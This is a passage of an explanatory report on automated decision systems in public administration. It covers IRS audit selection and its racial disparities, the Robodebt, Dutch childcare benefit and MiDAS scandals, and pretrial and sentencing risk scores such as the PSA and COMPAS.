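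In most of the IRS's AI projects on compliance and fraud, the software supplies a score or a recommendation and an official decides whether to go ahead, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Dependent Database did not work this way in 2014, and officials had the least say in selection where the taxpayers were poorest and the audits cost the least.

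As well as choosing returns to audit, the IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers, some 13,500 to 15,500 a year between 2010 and 2014, and checks each of those returns almost line by line. The random audits show how common errors are among people whom no model would have flagged. This gives the IRS an advantage over a bank, which never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Why most flags can be wrong

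Suppose that 2% of a million returns are fraudulent. A model catches 90% of the fraudulent returns and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Not fraudulent | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 67,000 taxpayers the model flags, 18,000 have committed fraud, which gives it a precision of 27%. Nearly three in four flagged taxpayers have committed no fraud, although the model wrongly flags only one in twenty non-fraudulent taxpayers. Non-fraudulent returns outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent ones. If only 0.2% of returns were fraudulent, the same model would have a precision of 3.5%.

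A second check can greatly improve precision. If the IRS compared the 67,000 flagged returns with fresh data, and that comparison again kept 90% of the fraudulent returns and 5% of the others, 16,200 fraudulent and 2,450 other returns would remain. Precision would rise to 87%, but the IRS would miss another 1,800 frauds. This gain is the reason to sort flags before opening an investigation, but it depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same outdated custody record, both will make the same mistake.

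Clifford told Bracken that the IRS is "99% accurate" in stopping identity theft refund fraud. He seems to have meant that it stops 99% of attempts. That would be a good result, but it wouldn't measure how many honest people had their refunds held up. In the example above, a model that caught 99% of fraud and flagged 5% of legitimate returns would have a precision of 29%, hardly better than before.

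If he meant that the IRS judges 99% of all returns correctly, the figure would be less impressive than it sounds, because 98% of the returns in the example are not fraudulent and a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate. To judge the system, we would need to know what share of fraud it catches, what share of honest returns it flags and how common fraud is. He was also talking only about stolen identities, so his remark is not evidence of how accurately the IRS chooses returns to audit.

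Precision also depends on what counts as a correct flag. In a simulation by Elzayn and colleagues, about 90% of the EITC returns that a model chose for audit contained some underreporting. This is far above 27%, mainly because mistakes on such returns are much more common than the fraud in the example. Many of these mistakes are innocent, and the taxpayer's accountant may have made them. A May 2025 report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog, was less favourable about the agency's actual audits. According to the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, the report found that the selection models had led to a high percentage of audits that ended with no change to the tax.

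### Whom the IRS audited

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, and its selection software does not use it. To find out whether audit rates still differed by race, Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate race from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood.

The method starts from the share of Americans who are Black, about 12%, and adjusts it for each clue. Suppose a woman's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, her surname is three times as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in her neighbourhood. The starting odds are 0.12 to 0.88, or 0.136. Multiplied by 2, 3 and 4, they become 3.27, which is a 77% probability that she is Black. The multiplication assumes that the three clues are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, so the researchers compared their estimates with about 2.5 million North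 Carolina voter records that state race, and found them reasonably accurate.

A probability of 77% does not establish whether this woman is Black, so they calculated the audit gap in two ways. The first counts her as 77% of a Black taxpayer and 23% of a non-Black one. Because this blends the two groups, it understates the gap. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The second fits a straight line to audit rates at different probabilities and compares the line's values at 0% and 100%. It overstates the gap because, even among people of the same race, the IRS more often audited those with a higher estimated probability of being Black. It gave a ratio of 4.7. The North Carolina records confirmed the direction of both errors, so the true ratio should lie between the two. The results were similar for other years between 2010 and 2018.

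Around 70% of the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers comes from unequal audit rates among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants, and the difference was especially large for unmarried men with dependants. Only about a fifth of the gap arises because the IRS audits EITC claimants more than other people and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit.

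Random audits showed that Black claimants tended to underreport by larger amounts than other claimants, but Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often even among people who had underreported similar amounts. Black taxpayers were underrepresented among the claimants who had underreported the most.

### What the software was looking for

A selection model needs a target. For the Dependent Database, the IRS chose refundable credits that were wrongly claimed, though it could have chosen all underreported tax. Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate both choices, keeping the overall audit rate for EITC claimants at 1.45%. For each target, they tried a perfect selector, which used the true amounts, and a realistic one, which used predictions based on information available before an audit.

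| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest total underreporting, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the model's target reverses the gap, and two hypothetical claimants show why. An uncle claims a nephew who lived with him for only five months and receives $4,000 in credits he is not entitled to. A contractor hides most of his income, so he appears poor enough for the EITC. He underpays by $20,000, but only $500 of that is the credit. Ranking by overclaimed credits puts the uncle first, while ranking by all unreported tax puts the contractor first.

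Black claimants more often claimed a dependent child they were not entitled to claim. On a lower estimate, auditors found this error among 26.6% of them, compared with 16.3% of other claimants. The researchers suggest that differences in marriage rates partly explain this, because someone who helps to raise an unmarried partner's child often cannot claim that child. The contractors who hid the most income were disproportionately not Black.

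The target explains only part of the disparity. Selecting returns by predicted overclaimed credits produced a wider gap than selecting them by the true amounts, so the prediction itself probably added to the disparity. The available records may contain more information about custody and parenthood for some families than for others. Elzayn and colleagues could not publish the details of the IRS's model, but a model they built to predict overclaimed credits produced almost the same gap as the IRS's actual selection. This is good but indirect evidence that the target was an important cause.

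The IRS had political and financial reasons for its choice. The government estimates that about a quarter of EITC spending is improper, and Congress has pressed the agency about it since 1997, when House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit in return for stricter enforcement. Like the Dutch tax authority in the childcare benefits scandal, the IRS has to police a benefit as well as collect taxes. Audits of credits are also cheap. An EITC audit cost the agency $23.09 on average, but $369.70 if the return included substantial business income. If the IRS targeted all unreported tax, such returns would go from 3% to 93% of EITC audits, and the total cost would rise nearly tenfold.

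Each audit would also find more. In the simulation, the average underreporting on the selected returns was $10,164 when the model predicted total underreporting, and $5,952 when it predicted overclaimed credits. By these figures, an audit would cost about $300 more and find about $4,200 more, which is worthwhile if Congress pays for the extra examiners. With a fixed budget, the IRS could do only about a tenth as many of these audits and might well find less in total. A tight budget can therefore lead an agency to focus on the taxpayers who are cheapest to audit, even if no official intends to single them out.

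The study first circulated as a working paper in January 2023. That May, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's initial findings also suggested that it audited Black taxpayers at higher rates. In September he announced that the agency would substantially reduce the number of audits by mail focused on the EITC and certain other credits. Reducing these audits would shrink the gap in percentage points even if the software's target stayed the same.

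A tax authority also has to choose between looking for any underpayment and looking for the most dollars. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), by Emily Black and colleagues, notes that the IRS has historically used a classifier, a model that predicts whether a taxpayer has misreported. A classifier ranks a return with a 90% chance of a $200 error above one with a 30% chance of a $20,000 error, although the expected error is $180 in the first and $6,000 in the second. When the researchers trained models to predict the amount instead, audits shifted substantially towards people with high incomes. Audits of these people more often need a face-to-face examiner, and between 2010 and 2019 the IRS lost 25% to 40% of the examiners who do such work, compared with 15% of those who audit by post.

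### Fewer staff, more AI

The cuts since then have been much larger. *It's hard to know exactly what the objective of DOGE was* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, removed more than a quarter of the IRS's 100,000 staff from February 2025. The agency hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, but its headcount stayed about the same, according to *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* (Heckman, 2026). The "AI-first IRS" is the plan of the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in 2025 that an "AI boom" would help make up for the lost staff.

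GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025. The agency had reported only 10 in August 2022, but comparing the two figures overstates the growth, because about 40 of the 126 already existed then and the other 84 began after May 2022. Most of the 126 were unfinished, and only 18 of the 43 uses listed for tax compliance and fraud were in operation. Other uses include chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions and software that rewrites computer code from the 1960s.

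Of the 126 uses, 65 were excluded from public reporting, either because the IRS considered them too sensitive or because they were exempt research projects. The public list can therefore be misleading about enforcement. FedScoop searched the list's 2025 edition for "collections" and "enforcement" and found nothing. GAO also found that the internal list omitted several AI tools bought to help build criminal cases.

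The staff cuts also removed people who build and supervise these systems. The research unit that leads much of this work lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and the team responsible for AI governance lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors. A separate team under the chief technology officer stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. Overall, the IRS lost about 40% of its IT staff, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026).

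Software can rank tax returns, but people still have to audit them. An official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy one model for prioritising returns because the programme might no longer have anyone to act on its results. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits brought in $3.5 billion less in the 2025 fiscal year, as thousands of auditors and other staff left. TIGTA acknowledges that the headcount is now in line with historical levels. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that TIGTA is instead concerned that the cuts came quickly and took many experienced employees.

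Fewer audits can also weaken the models over time, because they learn from the results of past audits. IRS officials told GAO that they may not have enough data to retrain models when a new tax law changes how people fill in their returns. A model trained on returns filed under the old law could then select worse cases, and more audits would find nothing. AI can help make up for staff cuts for a while, but audit models depend on the results that auditors produce.

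### Checking the models

According to the magazine Money, IRS policy treats AI as high-impact if it influences whether the agency audits a taxpayer or which parts of a return it examines. AI used to select audits must therefore follow the federal rules for high-impact systems, including independent review, which the IRS's governance policy also requires.

In September 2026 TIGTA published *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, a report on how far the agency followed such rules. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that IRS staff told the inspectors they had checked whether the data were suitable for their models. But only one of the five cases TIGTA examined had any documentation of the tests. Managers agreed that better records would probably improve their decisions, but they had not made record-keeping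 a priority.

Without the missing documents, an outsider cannot tell a careful check from a careless one, and with so many staff gone, the IRS may have trouble doing so too. But missing documents do not prove that the models are bad, and five cases are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole agency. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency now has hundreds of AI uses and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The IRS accepted TIGTA's recommendations and promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use.

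### An agent that prepares the case

In November 2026 Clifford said that the IRS was piloting an AI agent for the stage after returns are chosen, when taxpayers answer the agency's letters. He wants the agent to read a taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build a case and pass it to an employee, who can then decide. He said that people will always make the judgements. He gave no date for deployment, but expects the agency to extend the tool to other areas if the pilot succeeds.

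The agent could help the taxpayers whom postal audits burden most. A claimant whose refund is on hold benefits if the IRS reads her documents within a day instead of after months.

But whoever prepares a file influences the decision. For example, a claimant might enclose a note explaining that her nephew's school still has his mother's address because he moved in with her halfway through the school year. If the agent's summary mentions the school record but omits the note, the child will appear to have lived elsewhere. The official still makes the judgement, as Clifford promised, but bases it on the agent's version of the facts. Linking each statement in the summary to its source page would make wrong statements easy to find, but it would not reveal omissions. To find those, the official has to read the original reply, which takes some of the time the agent was meant to save.

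## What went wrong in the Australian, Dutch and Michigan systems?

A wrong flag does limited harm if an official still has to prove the case. In Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, agencies treated a discrepancy in their records as debt or fraud unless the person could disprove it. This reversed the burden of proof, the principle that whoever makes a claim against someone must prove it.

### Robodebt

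People on welfare in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight shrinks once the earnings pass a certain amount. Employers gave the Australian Taxation Office one figure for the whole year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, began to compare the two sets of records under a scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt.

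Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job and lives on benefits from January to June. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. The scheme would have divided her annual pay by the 26 fortnights of the year.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
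| Pay she reported to Centrelink | Not on benefits | A$0 |

She now appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits. To keep the sums simple, this example assumes that her benefit was A$550 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. With A$1,000 of income she would have been entitled to only A$100, so the scheme calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

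The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the department then invited the recipient to rebut the inference that she had under-reported her income, and demanded repayment if she failed to. According to a passage quoted in Greggery's *Justice for Robodebt* (2023), the system often averaged pay over whatever employment dates the employer had given. The example assumes a record that covered the full year, which would have produced the whole A$5,850 debt. If the record had said "July to December", the woman would have had no debt.

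Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay. Before Robodebt, officials had rarely used it, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence of regular income, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). In 2014 the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% of them differed. Some of these people would still have owed money, because a debt that was A$50 too high also counted as different. But the department knew before the launch that the method rarely gave the right amount.

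When criticism grew in early 2017, the department pointed out that about 80% of the letters it had sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measures accuracy, because recipients who did not answer could be given a debt based on averaged income, and the 80% included any of these debts that were false.

### Five years of legal warnings

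Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, advised in 2014 that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The department repeated its objections to Human Services in January 2015. Human Services officials removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from the proposal but kept the method. The version that reached a Cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that there would be no change to how income was assessed or overpayments calculated.

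Scott Morrison, then social services minister, had earlier signed a brief that mentioned the need for new legislation. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why that advice had changed.

The scheme survived 2017 partly because two departments misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. Social Services first withheld the 2014 advice, then sent it with a false explanation. The Ombudsman relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and ministers then cited his report to defend the scheme. In the same year, the consultancy PwC nearly finished a critical report, but the head of Human Services decided not to receive it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who had seen the errors in individual files, wrote directly to the head of Human Services,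 without effect.

Recipients who appealed sometimes won. In March 2017 a tribunal held that averaging did not provide enough evidence for a debt. Human Services did not appeal and went on averaging other people's income. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services a draft advice against the practice. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised.

Legal challenges finally forced the government to act. Greggery, senior counsel assisting the Royal Commission, recounts that a university student, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019. The department recalculated the debt, reduced it to zero and disputed whether the court still needed to rule. A second applicant, Deanna Amato, had a debt that officials could not eliminate by recalculating it. In September the Solicitor-General advised that the averaging was unlawful. In November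 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging and conceded Amato's case.

### What Robodebt cost

The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. It took money from current benefits and tax refunds, and sent debt collectors to people who did not reply. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving debts, and was confident that there were other such deaths.

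The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. The Attorney-General's Department puts the actual savings at A$406 million and the cost of running and dismantling the scheme at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Part of that cost was for large numbers of temporary staff, hired because recipients could not manage the online system that was supposed to replace staff.

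The Conversation reports that the government agreed in November 2020, in a first class-action settlement, to repay A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest. Lawyers for the victims appealed against that settlement after the Royal Commission revealed how much officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Fixed payments were due to begin between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. If all of the roughly 125,000 people mentioned in AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* share in the A$475 million, they will receive an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever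 class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Individual officials have faced few consequences. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not admit key statements they had made to the investigators.

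The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of them directly about automation. One was that agencies should explain their automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and give people a clear way to seek review. The other was that a public body should have the power to audit such systems. The government accepted 56 of the recommendations, at least in principle, but refused to repeal the rule that exempts Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests. By 2026 it had made the recommended changes to budget procedure and to how agencies answer the Ombudsman.

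The law professor Terry Carney, who ruled against the department in Robodebt cases as a tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons why agencies build such schemes. One practical cause has largely gone because Australian employers now report wages every payday. Those wage reports would have cleared the woman in the example, but only if an agency chose to use them properly.

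### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit from the tax authority in monthly advances, and the authority settles the final amount after the year ends. The poorest working parents could get nearly all their costs back, so they had the most to repay if the authority withdrew the benefit.

Parents had to prove that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. Until 2019 the tax authority treated this requirement as all or nothing. For example, a family might have costs of €10,000, a benefit of €9,000 and a share of €1,000, but have proof of paying only €900 of that share. Under a proportionate rule, the family would keep 90% of the €9,900 it could account for, or €8,910, and repay €90. The tax authority instead reclaimed all €9,000 in such cases. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, upheld this reading of the law for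 years, until October 2019.

One of the two main ways the Dutch tax authority found suspects was through childminding agencies. After a 2013 scandal over a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits, it set up a team to pursue agencies suspected of organising fraud. If the team suspected an agency, it treated the agency's customers as suspects too. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven.

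The authority also used a risk model trained on past applications that staff had marked correct or incorrect. The model gave applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. From 2016 to 2018, one factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was discriminatory. A foreign parent's entitlement depended on the right to live in the country, but officials could have checked residence status without treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the staff who examined a file could not see why its score was high.

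The Dutch risk-scoring model chose files for examination, officials decided what to do with them, and the Eindhoven families came under suspicion because of the agency they used. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025) therefore attribute too much to the model when they write, in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, that risk-scoring algorithms falsely labelled thousands of families as fraudsters. Their claim that minor discrepancies led to severe sanctions without a proper individual assessment is better supported.

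Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials could label parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from a repayment plan based on what they could afford. Some parents lost their homes or jobs. Statistics Netherlands counted about 2,000 children of affected parents who had been taken into care. It compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made such measures more likely. The comparison cannot rule out harm in particular families, but it is a reason not to attribute all the removals to the tax authority.

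As in Australia, an internal warning came early. In a March 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set the memo aside. That August, the National Ombudsman also criticised the authority's handling of the case. The families' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL uncovered the rest. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice". The government resigned the following month.

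The Dutch government promised each victim at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 people have applied, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Compensation has cost billions of euros. It is still unfinished because families with larger losses need an individual assessment. Palmen took charge of the compensation in December 2024, as a junior minister.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. MiDAS could complete a fraud case, from the first suspicion to the demand for money, without an official looking at it.

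One of MiDAS's methods closely resembled Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a worker earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, is laid off, and claims benefits for the other eight. Her $6,500 in wages becomes $500 in every week of the quarter, so she appears to have been working while claiming benefits.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. The questionnaire often went to an online account that she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she did not answer within ten days, the system treated her silence as evidence of intent, which fraud requires, and found her guilty of fraud.

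Michigan law at the time allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment. The worker in the example would have to repay $2,400 in benefits she had been entitled to and pay a $9,600 penalty, a total of $12,000 plus interest. She had 30 days to appeal, but many people first heard of the finding when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

The agency stopped fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. It then reviewed its cases from the previous two years.

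| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered about 22,000 of the automated cases. In the final figures, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings were wrong. The automated findings had a precision of 15%, in the sense used for tax audits above. A fraud finding could be wrong even if the person had been overpaid, because the overpayment could have resulted from an honest mistake.

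The state refunded about $21 million. Claimants also sought damages for the harm the wrongful seizures had caused, and the state argued for years that they could not sue it. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could, because the agency had taken their property without due process. The state settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in 2024.

### Who had to prove what

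| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefit | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Coded rules | Learned risk model, plus officials' own investigations | Mostly coded rules |
| What the person had to show | Her pay in each fortnight, sometimes years earlier | That she had paid her full share of the costs | That she had not lied |
| If she could not | A debt based on averaging | Repayment of the full benefit | Repayment plus a fourfold penalty |

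In each case the agency asked people for proof they might well not have, even if they were honest. By late 2016 Centrelink was using Robodebt to question pay from as far back as 2010, when few recipients would have expected to need their payslips again. Dutch parents sent in folders of receipts and were told that something was missing, but often not what it was. The agencies could have found the facts more easily. Centrelink could have asked employers for payroll records, as its staff had done before, but the new scheme saved money by leaving that work to recipients.

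The agencies also misinterpreted people's failure to respond. In Robodebt's 2015 pilot, about 60% of recipients did not respond to the department, far more than it had assumed. People move house, fall ill or fail to understand a letter, and those on benefits are more likely than most to be in a crisis. Treating silence as an admission therefore produces many false admissions, which are counted as successes in the system's own statistics.

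### How much of the harm came from software?

On the day the Robodebt report appeared, the computer scientist Anton van den Hengel objected to people blaming AI. In a statement by the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023), which he directed, he said the scheme had used no AI, only human decisions applied at scale. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) traces the design to a political culture in which Morrison presented himself as a "welfare cop". The Royal Commission took a similar view, finding that welfare fraud was minuscule and that ministers had for years given the public the opposite impression.

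Robodebt's history supports them. In the scheme's first year, officials processed the cases by hand, and they averaged incomes too. In 2017 the minister added a manual step before any debt could be raised from averaged income, but the debts were still unlawful. Dutch law made an even larger difference. If the Council of State had ruled in 2014 as it did in 2019, the same risk model would have sent the same families to the same officials, but the family in the example would have owed €90.

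The software contributed to the failure even though it used no AI. Before automation, the Australian department carried out about 20,000 reviews of this kind a year, so its list of 866,857 possible overpayments would have taken 43 years to review. The online system sent about 20,000 letters a week. It was also "extremely rigid", according to the Royal Commission (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*), so it could not make the exceptions that an officer like Taylor might have made.

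The Michigan cases provide the closest thing to a measurement of how much removing officials contributed to the errors. If the computer-only cases had been wrong only as often as those with some human involvement, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false findings of fraud. This is a rough estimate, because the agency did not assign cases at random and officials may have handled the clearer ones. The absence of officials also does not explain the remaining false findings, some 27,600, many of them in cases where an official had taken part.

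Harsh law and political pressure were therefore the main causes in the Netherlands and Australia, where they determined what a mistake would cost and kept the schemes going after lawyers had objected. Software contributed most in Michigan, where it made the accusation, judged the reply and imposed the penalty. Even in Michigan, though, the legislature had set the size of the penalty. In 2017 it cut the penalty for a first offence to the amount of the overpayment, so the laid-off worker would now owe $4,800 instead of $12,000, even though she had not committed fraud.

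## What do algorithms decide in courts?

Court cases helped to end Robodebt and Michigan's automated fraud findings, but courts also use algorithmic decision systems. US criminal courts use risk scores to help decide bail and sentences. Judges in several countries use LLMs to research the law and draft rulings. A few systems propose an outcome for a whole dispute. News stories about "AI judges" often don't distinguish between these uses, although a judge has far more work left to do with a risk score than with a finished draft.

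### Scoring defendants before trial

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. The hearing may last only a few minutes. Many courts give the judge the results of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, introduced in 2013. The foundation's researchers analysed about 750,000 past cases and chose nine factors that predicted whether released defendants would miss a court date or face a new arrest. Court staff can find all nine in official records, so they don't have to interview the defendant.

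The PSA consists of two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for a raised risk of a new violent arrest. Staff calculate each by adding points. Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for theft. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, and he missed a hearing last year, but he has never served a jail sentence.

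| Factor | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| Misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 7 |
| Score from 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

He does not get the violence flag. If he were 23, his score for a new arrest would be 4 instead of 5.

Each jurisdiction draws up a grid that turns the scores into a recommendation. One county might recommend releasing this man with regular phone calls, and another might recommend electronic monitoring. Local officials therefore choose how much risk to accept, as a bank does when it sets its cut-off. Judges can depart from the recommendation and often do.

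The foundation published the points, so a defence lawyer can redo the sum and notice, for example, a conviction that belongs to someone else. The factors do not include race, employment or address. But arrests and convictions depend partly on where the police patrol, so leaving out address does not remove its influence.

Prediction could in principle keep many people out of jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court when setting bail. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), summarised in Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), estimated that a machine-learned model could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. This simulation had the same problem as a bank's records, because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers got round this partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Some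 of the difference between the model and the judges arose because judges considered the seriousness of the charge, which the statute did not ask them to do.

### COMPAS and *State v. Loomis*

Other courts use COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe, now called Equivant. It uses a 137-item questionnaire about the person's criminal record, family, friends, work and attitudes. It then ranks the person against a comparison group on a scale from 1 to 10. A score of 8 means that about 70% of that group scored lower, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. Unlike the PSA's point system, the COMPAS formula is a trade secret.

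The many questions in COMPAS seem to add little accuracy. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) tested it on defendants in Florida and found its predictions correct in 65% of cases. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was correct in 67%.

The leading case on such scores began in La Crosse, Wisconsin, where prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation and sent Loomis to prison for six years.

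Loomis appealed. He argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score without seeing the formula, that using the score meant judging him by the record of a group, and that it improperly took his sex into account. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis*. The court pointed out that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year.

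The Wisconsin court restricted how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but they can consider it, along with other factors, when deciding whether the offender can be safely supervised in the community. Any report that contains scores must warn the judge about their limits, including that the formula is secret, that the tool lacks a validation study for Wisconsin, and that there are doubts about how it classifies minority offenders.

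These restrictions are hard to apply. Deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community often means deciding whether to send him to prison. And a judge who reads that scores may be too high for some groups doesn't know how much to discount a particular offender's score.

### The ProPublica dispute

Two months before the *Loomis* ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and looked up who faced new charges within two years. They counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

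| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| Share of reoffenders rated higher risk | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision of the "higher risk" rating | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica and Northpointe both described the same COMPAS data correctly, but they used different measures. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants because its false positive rate, the percentage of non-reoffenders it had rated higher risk, was nearly twice as high for them as for white defendants. Northpointe replied that a rating meant about the same whatever the defendant's race, since roughly six in ten people with a higher-risk rating reoffended in both groups.

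### Why the measures conflict

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the two measures depend on each other. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffends. If the system catches a share c of the reoffenders, it correctly flags c × p × N people. If its precision is v, then for every v correct flags there are 1 − v wrong ones, so it wrongly flags c × p × N × (1 − v)/v people. Dividing that number by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

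false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Now suppose that a system has a precision of 60% and catches 60% of reoffenders in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Half the group reoffends | 30% of the group reoffends |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

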